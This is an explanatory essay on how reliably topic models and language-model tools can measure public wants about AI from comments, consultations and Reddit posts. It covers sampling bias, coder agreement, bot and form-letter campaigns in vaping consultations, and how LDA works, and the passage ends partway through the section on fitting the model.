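# Can topic models of public comments reliably measure what people want from AI?

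## What it takes to measure wants from comments

A topic model is a computer program that sorts a large collection of texts into groups by the words or meanings they share, without a preset list of subjects. Researchers, governments and AI companies now use topic models, and newer tools that do a similar job with large language models, to sort what people write about AI, such as Reddit posts, replies to official consultations and answers typed to an interviewing chatbot. They count how much of the writing falls into each group and present the counts as a measure of what people want from AI. The sorting is fast and inexpensive, but the counts may not accurately reflect what people want. This is a measurement problem, and survey researchers worked on most of it long before AI was the subject.

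### Who counts comments, and why

Governments have the most practical reason to sort comments automatically, which is volume. In October 2025 Canada's industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), held a 30-day consultation on a new national AI strategy. More than 11,300 participants sent in over 64,600 responses to 26 questions. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the department built a pipeline from four commercial language models to sort the responses into themes, had staff check the output, and finished "months faster than traditional methods".

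Britain has gone further and built a standing tool called Consult. It generates a list of topics for each question in a consultation, then maps the topics onto the responses, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's description, *Consult*. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, with another 22 hours of expert checking. Officials think such tools could save 75,000 days of hand-sorting a year. Departments are already queuing for Consult, and a full rollout is planned for 2027, according to the UK government's waiting-list notice, *Consult* (2026).

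Academic researchers mostly use comments that people posted for other reasons. Chen, Khoei and Singh (2026), in *Exploring Public Converse on AI via Reddit*, compared three topic-modelling algorithms on AI forums, hoping that a better view of public opinion would "help foster responsible AI development". Yang, Han and Diesner (2025), in *Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit*, asked how the public perceives AI and said that 26 forums could offer "a sliver of an answer". By contrast, *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) draws conclusions about what fascinates and worries "the public" from keywords and engagement with videos about AI, although the people who engage with these videos have chosen to watch them.

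Companies can act on the results directly. Anthropic's model Claude sorted interviews with 80,508 of its users for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which states that the findings inform how the company builds Claude. Opinions affect the product through an alignment target, the statement of values, preferences or rules that developers train an AI system to follow. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitution as current examples. It takes the term from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), which defines it more technically as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, the score that training tries to raise.

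### From a public to a percentage

A corpus is the collection of texts being analyzed, and each text is a document. A topic is a group of words or documents that an algorithm has put together, before anyone names it. For example, *Analyzing User Perceptions of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Reddit* (2025) lists a topic that begins "copyright, work, book, like, law". The label "Legal and Ethical Concerns" is an interpretation of that list.

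A topic share is the proportion of a corpus that a model assigns to a topic. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), the topic of work, productivity and industrial application accounted for 37.33% of about 152,000 social media posts, the largest share of any topic. Shares need not add up to 100%. In that study, a post could have several topics, and the six largest shares add up to 103%.

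Getting from the public to such a percentage takes several steps, and each depends on an assumption. The steps are easier to see with an invented comment: "I don't want a chatbot that pretends to be my friend, but it should be polite."

| Step | What must hold | How the sample comment could go astray |
|---|---|---|
| The public to those who comment | Commenters want roughly what other people want, or the analyst can correct for the difference | Its writer cares enough about chatbots to post; a neighbour with no such interest writes nothing |
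| Those who comment to their text | People write down what they want, and the corpus keeps it | A filter for short comments drops its 16 words |
| Text to topics | Documents in one group concern the same thing, and a second run finds much the same groups | "Chatbot" and "friend" put it among posts by people who enjoy AI companions |
| Topics to labels | The name fits most of the group, and another reader would choose a similar one | An analyst names the group "AI companionship" |
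| Labels to shares | The share matches what careful readers would count | It adds one to companionship, and nobody counts the request for politeness |
| Shares to a claim about wants | Mentioning a subject reveals what the writer wants done about it | A headline announces demand for AI friends |

*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), a framework for research on online behaviour, sorts such failures into two categories from survey methodology. Representation errors concern who is in the data, and measurement errors concern what the data capture about them. The categories overlap because removing a text can also remove its writer from the data. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) began with 13,698 comments to US agencies and excluded 10,452 as too short to contain much substance. Individuals had written about 80% of the excluded comments. That filter is sensible for a study of how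 evidence reaches regulators, but the remaining comments would be a poor guide to what individuals want.

ISED's summary of the Canadian consultation named themes but gave no percentages for them. The technology news site BetaKit then made its own count. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports that words associated with economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words associated with harms in 34.6%, and concludes that Canadians are as concerned about the harms as they are excited about the benefits. That conclusion extends a count of consultation entries to the whole country and treats word use as a measure of excitement and concern.

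Some of the words BetaKit counted may also have come from the government's consultation questions, since people tend to reuse a question's words when they answer it. The ten most frequent word families were ethics, sector, industry, investment, risk, environment, talent, funding, training and education. Seven of them appear in the questions, in phrases such as "ethically grounded" and "business enabling environment".

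In the June 2026 foreword to ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the minister described a plan to pursue AI's opportunities while facing its risks as "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". That may be right, but the 26 questions did not include whether Canada should adopt AI faster, slower or not at all, and neither the government's themes nor BetaKit's percentages can substitute for an answer.

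### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what its users say it captures. A measure can be reliable and have no validity at all.

*Analyzing User Perceptions of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Reddit* counts the most common words in 10,733 Reddit entries about systems such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, finds "like" among them, and infers that most users are interested and optimistic. Anyone who repeats the count on the same entries will get the same number, so the count is perfectly reliable. But people also write "models like ChatGPT" and "it looks like", and the word appears in the study's copyright topic, next to "book" and "law", so its frequency doesn't show how users feel about AI.

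Sen and colleagues describe a subtler version of the problem, in which the measure captures an attitude but not quite the right one. A researcher who treats favourable tweets about a president as approval may be picking up reactions to the president's private life, whereas the standard survey question is about how the president is handling the job.

Poor reliability limits validity. If two runs of a model on the same comments give 10% and 30% as the share about privacy, at least one figure is wrong.

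When people sort comments, or check a machine's sorting, the usual test of reliability is whether two coders agree. (A coder is a reader who assigns texts to categories under written rules, called a codebook.) The raw percentage of agreement can flatter them badly. Suppose two coders go through 100 comments and tag those that concern privacy. Each tags 20, and they agree on 80 of the 100. Had they tagged at random at those rates, both would have tagged a comment 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both would have passed over it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so chance alone would produce 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the coders covered:

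$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

The figure is low because the coders agreed mostly on which comments were not about privacy. Both tagged the same 10 comments, each tagged 10 that the other did not, and neither tagged the remaining 70. They agreed on 80% of all the comments, but on only a third of the 30 that at least one of them thought relevant. A coder who never tagged anything would also agree with either of them 80% of the time, with a kappa of zero.

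The same 80% can be a good result elsewhere. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* compared machine coding of stance (whether a post is for or against the thing it discusses) with human coding. The two agreed on 80% of posts, and kappa was 0.716. That implies chance agreement of only about 30%, so the match was much harder to get by luck.

For this reason, official accuracy figures are often hard to interpret. ISED reports that its pipeline had "at least a 90% success rate" in assigning responses to categories, but as BetaKit noted, the department did not explain how it determined success. The British figures are more detailed but still need careful reading. Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time, but matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. The F1 score,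 which combines the share of the right tags a coder finds with the share of the coder's tags that are right, gives a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. Consult still does better on this measure, but its lead is much smaller than in the agreement rates.

### Three uses, three standards

How much this matters depends on what the results are for. Someone who only wants to discover issues can tolerate a lot of error. From the sample comment alone, a designer could learn that courtesy and friendship are separate things, even if the writer wasn't typical. A badly formed topic wastes some reading time, but missing a concern that few people raise is more serious. ISED took outside advice on refining its search for "meaningful minority opinions".

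Estimating how common an issue is requires far more than identifying it, because every step in the table has to hold and the combined error has to be smaller than the differences the analyst reports. BetaKit's top two figures differ by one percentage point. If its list of harm words missed one relevant entry in twenty and its list of economic words missed none, the true order would be the reverse. Some researchers identify issues first and estimate their frequency separately. For *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026), people coded Reddit posts by hand to identify the concerns and wrote a codebook from them. A language model then applied the codebook to the full set of relevant posts to estimate how often each concern came up.

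Setting rules for a model is the most demanding use, and better counting is not enough for it. A developer who wanted to honour the sample comment would need to know whether each half of it expresses support or opposition, in what situations it applies, and what should give way when a lonely user asks the chatbot to be a friend. Klingefjord and colleagues make a related complaint about an earlier project that drew principles for a model from public statements and votes. "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice" were among the statements that won wide support. They doubt that a vote for such a sentence shows that the voter holds any particular value, let alone the same one as the next voter. A topic can also have a large share of the comments without meeting two of their criteria for a good alignment target, which are legitimacy (the people affected recognise and endorse the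 values in it) and robustness (a well-funded outsider would find it hard to sway).

Training a model on one value can also change how well it adheres to others. Liu and colleagues trained models on one value at a time and measured these shifts. The similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted the shift (a correlation of 0.05), while the best methods, which used the models' internal activity, reached 0.45. A developer who adds "be polite" to an alignment target because many people asked for it would therefore still have to train a model and test what else had changed.

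## Who comments and who does not

A topic share describes only the texts an analyst collects, and most members of the public never write one. People decide whether to join a platform, whether to post there and whether to post about AI, and the analyst decides which posts to collect. If any of these decisions is correlated with what people want from AI, the views in the collected posts will differ from the public's. No topic model can reveal this difference, because it has no text from people who did not post.

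### Platforms, posters and search terms

Platforms reach different parts of the public. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American adults in 2025, 84% said they used YouTube, 26% Reddit and 21% X. In Pew's 2023 survey, 44% of adults under 30 used Reddit, against 3% of those aged 65 and over. YouTube comes closest to reaching everyone, but the 84% includes people who watch videos and may never comment on them.

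Among people who post, a minority writes most of the text. Pew found in 2021 that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter (now X) produced 97% of the tweets. The number of comments per person also varies between forums. In a University of Rochester study, *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023), Qi, Pan and colleagues collected 33,912 Reddit comments about AI and listed the ten forums that supplied the most. In r/technology, 1,864 people wrote 2,440 comments. In r/aiwars, where people argue about AI, 249 people wrote 1,227, or about five each. That forum supplied 6.5% of the ten forums' comments but 2.6% of their authors. Art and creativity dominated its discussions, so art looks more important in a count of comments than in a count of people. An analyst can correct for this by giving every author the same total weight, but people who never post would still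 be missing.

The mix of forums matters as much as the mix of people. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) compared discussions of AI across education forums on Reddit. In r/AskProfessors, faculty wrote about 70% of the material that the study could classify by author role, and the leading theme was enforcing rules against misconduct (22%). In r/UniUK, where the faculty share was 33%, the leading theme was AI detection (24%), and career anxiety came joint second. r/UniUK had 3.6 times as many comments about AI, so a report that pooled the two forums to describe what "people in education" care about would mostly describe r/UniUK.

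Keyword filters then keep only comments that use certain words. The Rochester team searched for 14 terms, including "AI", "LLM", "OpenAI" and "Midjourney", but not "chatbot". That search would miss the sample comment from the previous section, whose writer wants a polite chatbot that doesn't pretend to be a friend. Filters also let in comments about other subjects. Video game players have long used "AI" for computer-controlled opponents, and the second-largest topic in the Rochester study had the keywords "game, play, player, video, chess". Some comments in that topic may be unrelated to ChatGPT or its rivals.

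Language also affects whose views a corpus captures. Leiter and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT: A Meta-Analysis after 2.5 Months*, examined about 300,000 tweets in several languages and found mostly positive sentiment. According to *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023), that result held for English, but tweets in other languages were more negative. An English-only corpus from those weeks would have overstated how positive Twitter users worldwide were about ChatGPT.

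Finally, people with strong feelings are more likely to comment. Suppose a tenth of the public feels strongly about an issue and one in ten of them comments, while only one in a hundred of everyone else does. That tenth then writes more than half of the comments. Official consultations have the same problem. When the Scottish Government asked in 2022 about tighter rules on vape advertising, the responses came mainly from two opposed groups, according to REHIS, Scotland's environmental health institute. One group was smokers, ex-smokers, vapers and people who knew a vaper, and the other was people who thought the advertising was too attractive.

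### The Rochester study

The best-known finding of the Rochester study is that technology communities are more divided over AI than general ones. Qi and colleagues collected comments from 388 forums between 30 November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and 8 June 2023. They grouped the comments with BERTopic, a program that clusters texts by their embeddings, and had ChatGPT label each comment positive, neutral or negative. Jiebo Luo, who led the study, told the local news site Rochester Beacon that the technology community more often held strongly positive or strongly negative opinions, and attributed this to the commenters' knowledge of the subject. The site's article, *UR study finds views on AI are split*, presented the finding as a contrast with "the general public".

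Qi and colleagues compared technology-centred forums with others, using only the ten forums with the most comments. They classed seven as technology-centred, with 15,514 comments between them. The other three, with 3,250 comments, were r/Futurology, r/wallstreetbets and r/slatestarcodex, which are for people interested in the future, in risky stock market bets, and in a blog that often discusses AI. None of these three is a sample of the general public, or even of Reddit.

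The forums also attract different people, which may explain the division more simply than knowledge does. A forum about AI attracts enthusiasts and opponents, and the technology group includes r/aiwars, where people go to argue. In a forum about the stock market, AI comes up in passing among people who joined for another reason. Strong views would then be more common in the AI forums even if knowledge had no effect on opinion. Errors in ChatGPT's sentiment labels could also create a difference between forums or hide one, if they fall unevenly across forums. The labels reached an F1 score of 0.7 against 200 comments that two researchers had labelled by hand.

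The study's topics need the same caution. The largest was the consciousness and intelligence of AI, with 1,488 comments, while AI and job automation had 581. But a fifth of the corpus came from r/singularity, a forum about the idea that machine intelligence will one day far surpass our own, and its members could be expected to discuss machine consciousness. The researchers acknowledged that their commenters might differ from the broader population, Rochester Beacon reported.

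### Why a larger corpus does not help

The usual margin of error covers only chance variation in random samples, and commenters are not a random sample. Large corpora look reassuring because this margin shrinks as a sample grows. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out what determines the error whether or not the sample is random.

Take a population of $N$ people and a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI companies should slow down. Let $G$ be 1 for each person who would say yes and 0 for everyone else. Let $R$ be 1 for each of the $n$ people whose response is in the data and 0 for the rest. Then $f = n/N$ is the fraction of the population in the data, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $G$ across the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between $R$ and $G$, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The respondents' average differs from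 the population's by the covariance of $R$ and $G$, divided by $f$. Since the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, this comes to

$$\bar G_n-\bar G_N=\frac{\rho\,\sqrt{f(1-f)}\;\sigma}{f}=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma$$

The result follows from algebra alone, so it holds however people came to respond, as long as the data record their answers correctly. Random sampling keeps $\rho$ on the order of $1/\sqrt{N}$ because nobody's chance of selection depends on their answer. When people volunteer, their chance of responding can depend on their answer, so $\rho$ may not stay that small.

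How many random responses would be as accurate as the data in hand? A random sample of size $n_{\text{eff}}$ has a squared error of about $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ on average. Setting that equal to the square of the error above makes $\sigma$ cancel and leaves

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

Suppose 80,508 people, the number Anthropic interviewed, volunteer their views, and someone takes them to represent a population of 250 million. Then $f$ is 0.000322. If $\rho$ is 0.005, the effective sample size is 0.000322 / 0.000025, or about 13.

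When almost nobody responds, even a correlation of 0.005 means a large relative difference in response rates. If the population is evenly split, the first formula gives an error of 14 percentage points, so 64% of the respondents say yes. That happens when about 4.1 in every 10,000 people on the yes side respond and 2.3 in every 10,000 on the no side. The usual margin of error would be about a third of a percentage point. Recruiting another 80,508 people through the same channel would shrink that margin but leave the estimate at 64%, because the mix of respondents would be the same. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

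The figure of 0.005 comes from Meng, who compared a large survey with the result of the 2016 US presidential election and found a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and voting for Donald Trump. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) repeated the analysis for 2024 and found the same problem in a survey of 60,000 people whom the pollster had picked to match the adult population. Among confirmed voters, the correlation was −0.0030. Using all respondents, including non-voters, Chooi calculated effective sample sizes of between 12 and 22 in every state. California's 4,035 respondents were equivalent to a random sample of 13, and Wyoming's 88 to a random sample of 17.

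Nobody can calculate $\rho$ for opinions about AI from the comments alone, because that requires the true population average. The effective size of 13 therefore illustrates what a modest bias can do. With $\rho$ at 0.001, the same 80,508 responses would have an effective size of about 320. A forum that attracts mainly one side of an argument could have an effective size below 13.

COVID-19 vaccination offered a rare chance to check big surveys against a known answer, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published dose counts. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with the CDC's count.

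| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error by mid-May 2021 | Weights adjusted for education and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | No |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points | Yes |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points | Yes |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its pollster recruited a panel by post from a random sample of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who lacked them. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses estimated the vaccination rate no better than 10 random responses would have. In India, too, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was less accurate than one with 2,700, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023).

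Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, objected in *Big data, big problems*. They accepted that it overestimated vaccination but pointed out that they had built it to spot trends and local outbreaks. A steady bias does little harm to either task. By early May, the survey's ranking of the states by vaccination rate had a correlation of 0.8 with the CDC's, and by the summer a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank them equally well. They also noted that Meng's formula leaves out inaccurate answers, a separate source of error in any survey.

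Reinhart and Tibshirani are right that a dataset can be poor for one purpose and good for another, and Meng makes the same point. A corpus of comments might track changes in concern about AI without measuring its level, but only if the bias stays steady. In the vaccine surveys the bias grew, with the Facebook survey's error rising from a few points in January to 17 in May. Comment data seem at least as vulnerable to this problem. After a major AI release, a forum may fill with posts about jobs because its members have become more worried, or because worried people have joined.

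### What weighting can repair

Survey researchers deal with an unrepresentative sample by weighting it. In post-stratification, the analyst divides respondents into groups, finds the average within each group, and combines the averages in proportion to the groups' sizes in the population. Suppose 80% of commenters are men and 20% are women, and 30% of the men and 50% of the women mention privacy. The unweighted share of commenters who mention privacy is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%. For a population that is half men and half women, the weighted share is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 40%.

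Weighting comments by demographic group requires knowing who wrote them. Reddit comments come with a username, but most users don't state their age, sex or education. Researchers can try to infer these from what people write, but any mistakes carry over into the weights. Official consultations are often better placed because their organizers can ask respondents for this information.

Even a consultation that collects good demographic data can have very few responses from some groups. Britain's 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping asked people their age, and the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) compares the respondents with the population. People aged 35 to 54 made up 48% of the individuals who responded but 26% of the population. Only 248 of the 27,025 individuals were between 13 and 17, although the consultation was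 partly about children's access to vapes. Weighting the responses to match the population would mean counting each teenager's answer nearly 12 times as much as that of someone aged 45 to 54. The 248 would also have to represent teenagers who would never answer a government consultation.

Any such weighting assumes that, within each group, the people who respond want the same things as the people who don't. The vaccine surveys show how badly this assumption can fail. Weighting made the Household Pulse match the population on education and race, but its estimate was still 14 points off. People who answer a government survey about the pandemic may be keener on vaccines than others of the same age, race and education. Likewise, two 30-year-old graduates may have very different opinions of AI if only one of them spends a lot of time on r/singularity.

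The usual statistics do not show this failure. Analysts often report an "effective sample size" after weighting, which sounds like Meng's measure. As *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains, the standard version accounts for the extra noise from uneven weights but ignores any remaining selection bias. For the Household Pulse, it would be about 16,000 out of 75,000 responses. Once Bradley and colleagues included the bias, the effective sample size by May 2021 was fewer than 750, a loss of over 99%.

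Adjusting a survey for the known error in an earlier one can improve it more than adjusting for demographics. Chooi used the data defect correlation from 2016 to adjust the 2024 survey, which cut the typical error in its estimates of Trump's state vote shares from 13 percentage points to 5. The method worked because the bias was similar in both elections. No election reveals the error in estimates of opinion on AI, but a representative survey with the same question could.

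### Form letters, fake names and bots

Many official consultations receive organized input as well as comments from people writing for themselves, and the organized responses can far outnumber the rest. When Britain consulted on plain packaging for cigarettes, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). In Australia, 26% of individual responses to a consultation on vaping contained text from a template that the tobacco and vaping industry had circulated, according to Davey's *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (2023).

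The largest known case of fake comments occurred in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million. The New York attorney general's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign with funding from the broadband industry was responsible for 8.5 million of these, which backed repeal in the names of real people who had not agreed to it. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments opposing repeal under invented names. The Pew Research Center found in 2017 that only 6% of the comments were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of the total.

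The British vaping consultation faced a different kind of attack. It drew 118,756 responses, and the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) judged 90,835 of them (76%) to be the work of bots. DHSC published that figure in early 2024 and explained that these responses didn't fit the path a person takes through the form. Many were duplicates that arrived in rapid bursts from a few internet addresses.

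In October 2026 Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published a study of the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control*, using data they obtained through a freedom of information request. All but two of the bot responses answered just three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If DHSC had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, whereas 79.6% supported them once the bots were excluded.

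DHSC classified the responses as bot-generated, although the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) says that the researchers "found" this. Maani and Gilmore could not check the classification because the department withheld the technical data, and they could not tell who was responsible. As Bot Mutiny points out, the study does not identify the technology the senders used, although the Guardian called them AI bots.

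Luckily for the topic model, the bots only ticked boxes and left the form's 27 spaces for written answers blank. DHSC ran individuals' written answers through the model, and at least two officials named the themes. Including the bots' responses would have reversed the headline percentage but left the topics unchanged. A language model can now fill in such spaces cheaply and word each answer differently. Génération Sans Tabac accuses Philip Morris of doing something like this in *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, though the group campaigns against the tobacco industry. In Australia, Chappell says in *What the bot?*, AI-powered bots posed as hundreds of participants in an online survey about the future of Perth.

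Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. A consultation that requires proof of identity may lose the people who were already least likely to respond.

### Whether a form letter counts

Copies distort a topic model in two ways. First, they can create a topic. The algorithms group words that often appear together or texts that are similar, so 500 copies of one letter may produce a topic specific to that letter, including its greeting and turns of phrase. Second, copies change the shares of all the other topics. Suppose 50 of 1,000 separate comments are about copyright and 100 are about privacy, and a campaign then sends in 500 copies of a letter about copyright. Copyright rises from 5% to 37%, and privacy falls from 10% to 7%, although nobody has changed their mind about privacy. If the analyst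 keeps only one copy of the letter, copyright returns to 5%.

Software can easily find exact copies of a form letter. It has more trouble when signers add a sentence of their own, and the analyst must then decide how similar two texts have to be to count as one. This matching fails when a language model rewords each letter. An embedding model would still place the reworded letters close together, so they would look like letters from many people who had arrived at the same concern independently.

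Software can't settle whether to remove the copies. The decision is easy when one person responds several times. In the Scottish consultation on vape advertising, five people sent a total of 12 duplicates, and the analysts kept only the latest response from each person, according to the Scottish Government's *Vaping products*. The decision is harder when 500 people sign the same letter. Each of them chose to sign, perhaps because the letter expressed their view better than they could have, and dropping 499 of them treats a petition as one person's opinion. But the organizer chose the subject and the words, so a signature is decent evidence that the signer agrees with the letter and much weaker evidence that the signer would have raised the subject unprompted.

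It therefore makes sense to report the number of people who signed each letter separately from each topic's share of the distinct texts. Readers can then see both the campaign's size and what people wrote without its help. Combining the two in a single percentage hides the choice of how to combine them.

Similar wording doesn't prove that a campaign is fake. The European Commission received 18,480 responses to a consultation on taxing vapes and nicotine pouches, mostly from consumers who opposed the plan. Critics said that thousands of them used terms coined by the tobacco industry. The Critic's *Disengaging from the stakeholders* replied that these were active citizens whose opinions the campaigners disliked. Both descriptions could be true of the same response, since people pick up vocabulary from others who share their view. Comments written by real people can also express the opinions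 of whoever paid for them. Canadian Government Executive's *Bot armies in public consultations* (2018) describes low-wage workers who do the same job as political bots for piece rates.

### What a survey would miss

Comments can be useful even if they aren't representative. A random sample of 1,000 adults would include only a handful of university teachers, too few to show what AI has done to their work, while r/AskProfessors supplied 5,180 comments about it. When a question mostly affects a small group, a forum where that group gathers may be a better source than a random sample, as long as the analyst describes the results as coming from the forum.

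Surveys are also limited to the questions somebody thought to ask. In the vaping consultation, people used the text boxes to call for a licensing scheme for shops that sell vapes, ask for an exemption for shisha because of its cultural importance to some groups, and complain about a loophole that let retailers give away free samples. The complaint about free samples came up under a question that was not directly related, about how long businesses should have to adapt to the new rules. The UK government considered the licensing scheme and rejected it as a burden on business and local authorities. It judged the idea on its merits and did not need to estimate how many people wanted it.

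Finding issues that a consultation didn't ask about still depends on who responds. If a group doesn't comment, any issues that only its members would have raised are missing from the comments, and weighting can't add them. The vaping consultation heard from just 45 people aged 13 or 14, so very few people could have reported a problem that only children of that age would have noticed.

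## How LDA turns words into topics

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is a long-established method for grouping the contents of a corpus. Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced it in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003). LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words, which gives every word in the vocabulary a probability. Its only input is a table of word counts, and it derives the topics from which words tend to appear in the same documents. A reader can check the central calculation by hand. Language models can now group comments too, but Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) that high-risk decisions can require more transparency than an off-the-shelf language model provides.

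### From a comment to a row of counts

The table has a row for each document and a column for each word in the vocabulary, and each cell holds the number of times the word appears in the document. Statisticians call this a bag of words because it ignores word order. Analysts usually clean the text first, to shrink the table and remove words that reveal little about a document's subject. Typical cleaning does the following to the sample comment, "I don't want a chatbot that pretends to be my friend, but it should be polite."

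| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| Count the words | "be" twice and 14 other words once each |
| Remove stop words | chatbot, friend, polite, pretends, want |
| Reduce words to stems | chatbot, friend, polit, pretend, want |
| Drop rare words | The same five stems, if enough other comments use them |

Stop words are common words, such as "the" and "is", that appear in documents on any subject. Many lists of them include "don't" and "should", which carry much of this comment's opinion. The comment "I want a chatbot that pretends to be my friend, but it shouldn't be polite" could be reduced to the same five stems. The lists are also inconsistent. Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018), in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, examined 52 popular English lists and warned of surprises such as a list that includes "hasn't" but not "hadn't". They also found "computer" treated as a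 stop word, though it could be relevant in comments about AI.

Keeping "don't" is of limited help because the table doesn't record which word it negated. In *The Structural Topic Model and Applied Social Science*, Roberts, Stewart and colleagues (2013) analyzed survey answers about immigration and found a topic whose leading words included "dont", "paper", "hard" and "try". A reader can't tell from the list alone what the respondents didn't do, have or want.

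Stemming cuts off word endings so that "pretend", "pretends" and "pretending" share a column. The widely used Porter stemmer also turns both "polite" and "political" into "polit", so a request for polite answers and a complaint about political bias both add to the same column.

Dropping rare words can remove whole comments. The guide to *stm*, a popular topic-modelling package (Roberts, Stewart and Tingley, 2019), uses a threshold of 15 documents for rare words in one example and notes that a document containing only rare words is dropped from the data. A short comment that raises an unusual concern may therefore be removed before the model runs. Cleaning choices can also change the topics the model finds in the remaining comments.

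### The model

LDA starts from a simplified account of how documents come to contain the words they do. The account has three parts:

1. Each topic $k$ has a list of word probabilities, $\phi_k$.
2. Each document $d$ has a mixture of topics, $\theta_d$, whose shares add up to 1.
3. For each position in the document, chance picks a topic according to $\theta_d$ and then a word according to that topic's list.

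The probability that a given position in document $d$ holds the word $w$ is therefore

$$P(w \mid d)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_{dk}\,\phi_{kw}$$

where $K$ is the number of topics. Suppose a comment is 75% about companionship and 25% about manners, and "friend" has a probability of 0.10 in the first topic and 0.02 in the second. Each position then has a probability of 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.08 of holding "friend".

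The mixtures themselves come from a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability density to every possible set of shares:

$$p(\theta_d)\propto\prod_{k=1}^{K}\theta_{dk}^{\,\alpha-1}$$

When $\alpha$ is below 1, the density is highest where most of the shares are close to zero, so the model gives more probability to documents with only a few topics. When $\alpha$ is above 1, it gives more probability to more even mixtures. A second Dirichlet distribution, with parameter $\beta$, does the same for the words in each topic. (In Blei and colleagues' paper, $\beta$ stands for the word probabilities themselves.) The analyst has to choose $K$ in advance, and a different choice gives different topics.

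People don't write comments by drawing words at random, and Blei and colleagues didn't claim that they do. In a footnote, they explained that they used the word "topics" to appeal to intuition and made "no epistemological claims" for them beyond their usefulness in representing word probabilities. The model can still be useful, but its topics may not correspond to concerns that anyone has.

### Fitting the model

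Fitting LDA means working backwards from the words to the topics that could have produced them. Five words can be assigned to two topics in 32 ways, but for 50,000 words and 20 topics the number is 20 to the power of 50,000, which is too many to try. *Finding scientific topics* (Griffiths and Steyvers, 2004) instead used Gibbs sampling, which improves the assignments one word at a time.

The algorithm begins by giving every word in the corpus a random topic. It then takes a single word, removes it from the counts, calculates how probable each topic is for that word given all the other assignments, and draws a new topic at random with those probabilities. After adding the word back to the counts, it moves on to the next one. For an occurrence of word $w$ in document $d$, the probability of topic $k$ is

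$$P(\text{topic } k)\propto\frac{(n_{dk}+\alpha)(n_{kw}+\beta)}{n_k+V\beta}$$

Here $n_{dk}$ is the number of other words in the document that currently have topic $k$, $n_{kw}$ is the number of other occurrences of $w$ in the corpus that have topic $k$, and $n_k$ is the number of all other words in the corpus that have topic $k$. $V$ is the number of words in the vocabulary. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act like small extra counts, so a topic that has not yet appeared in a document still has some chance of being drawn.

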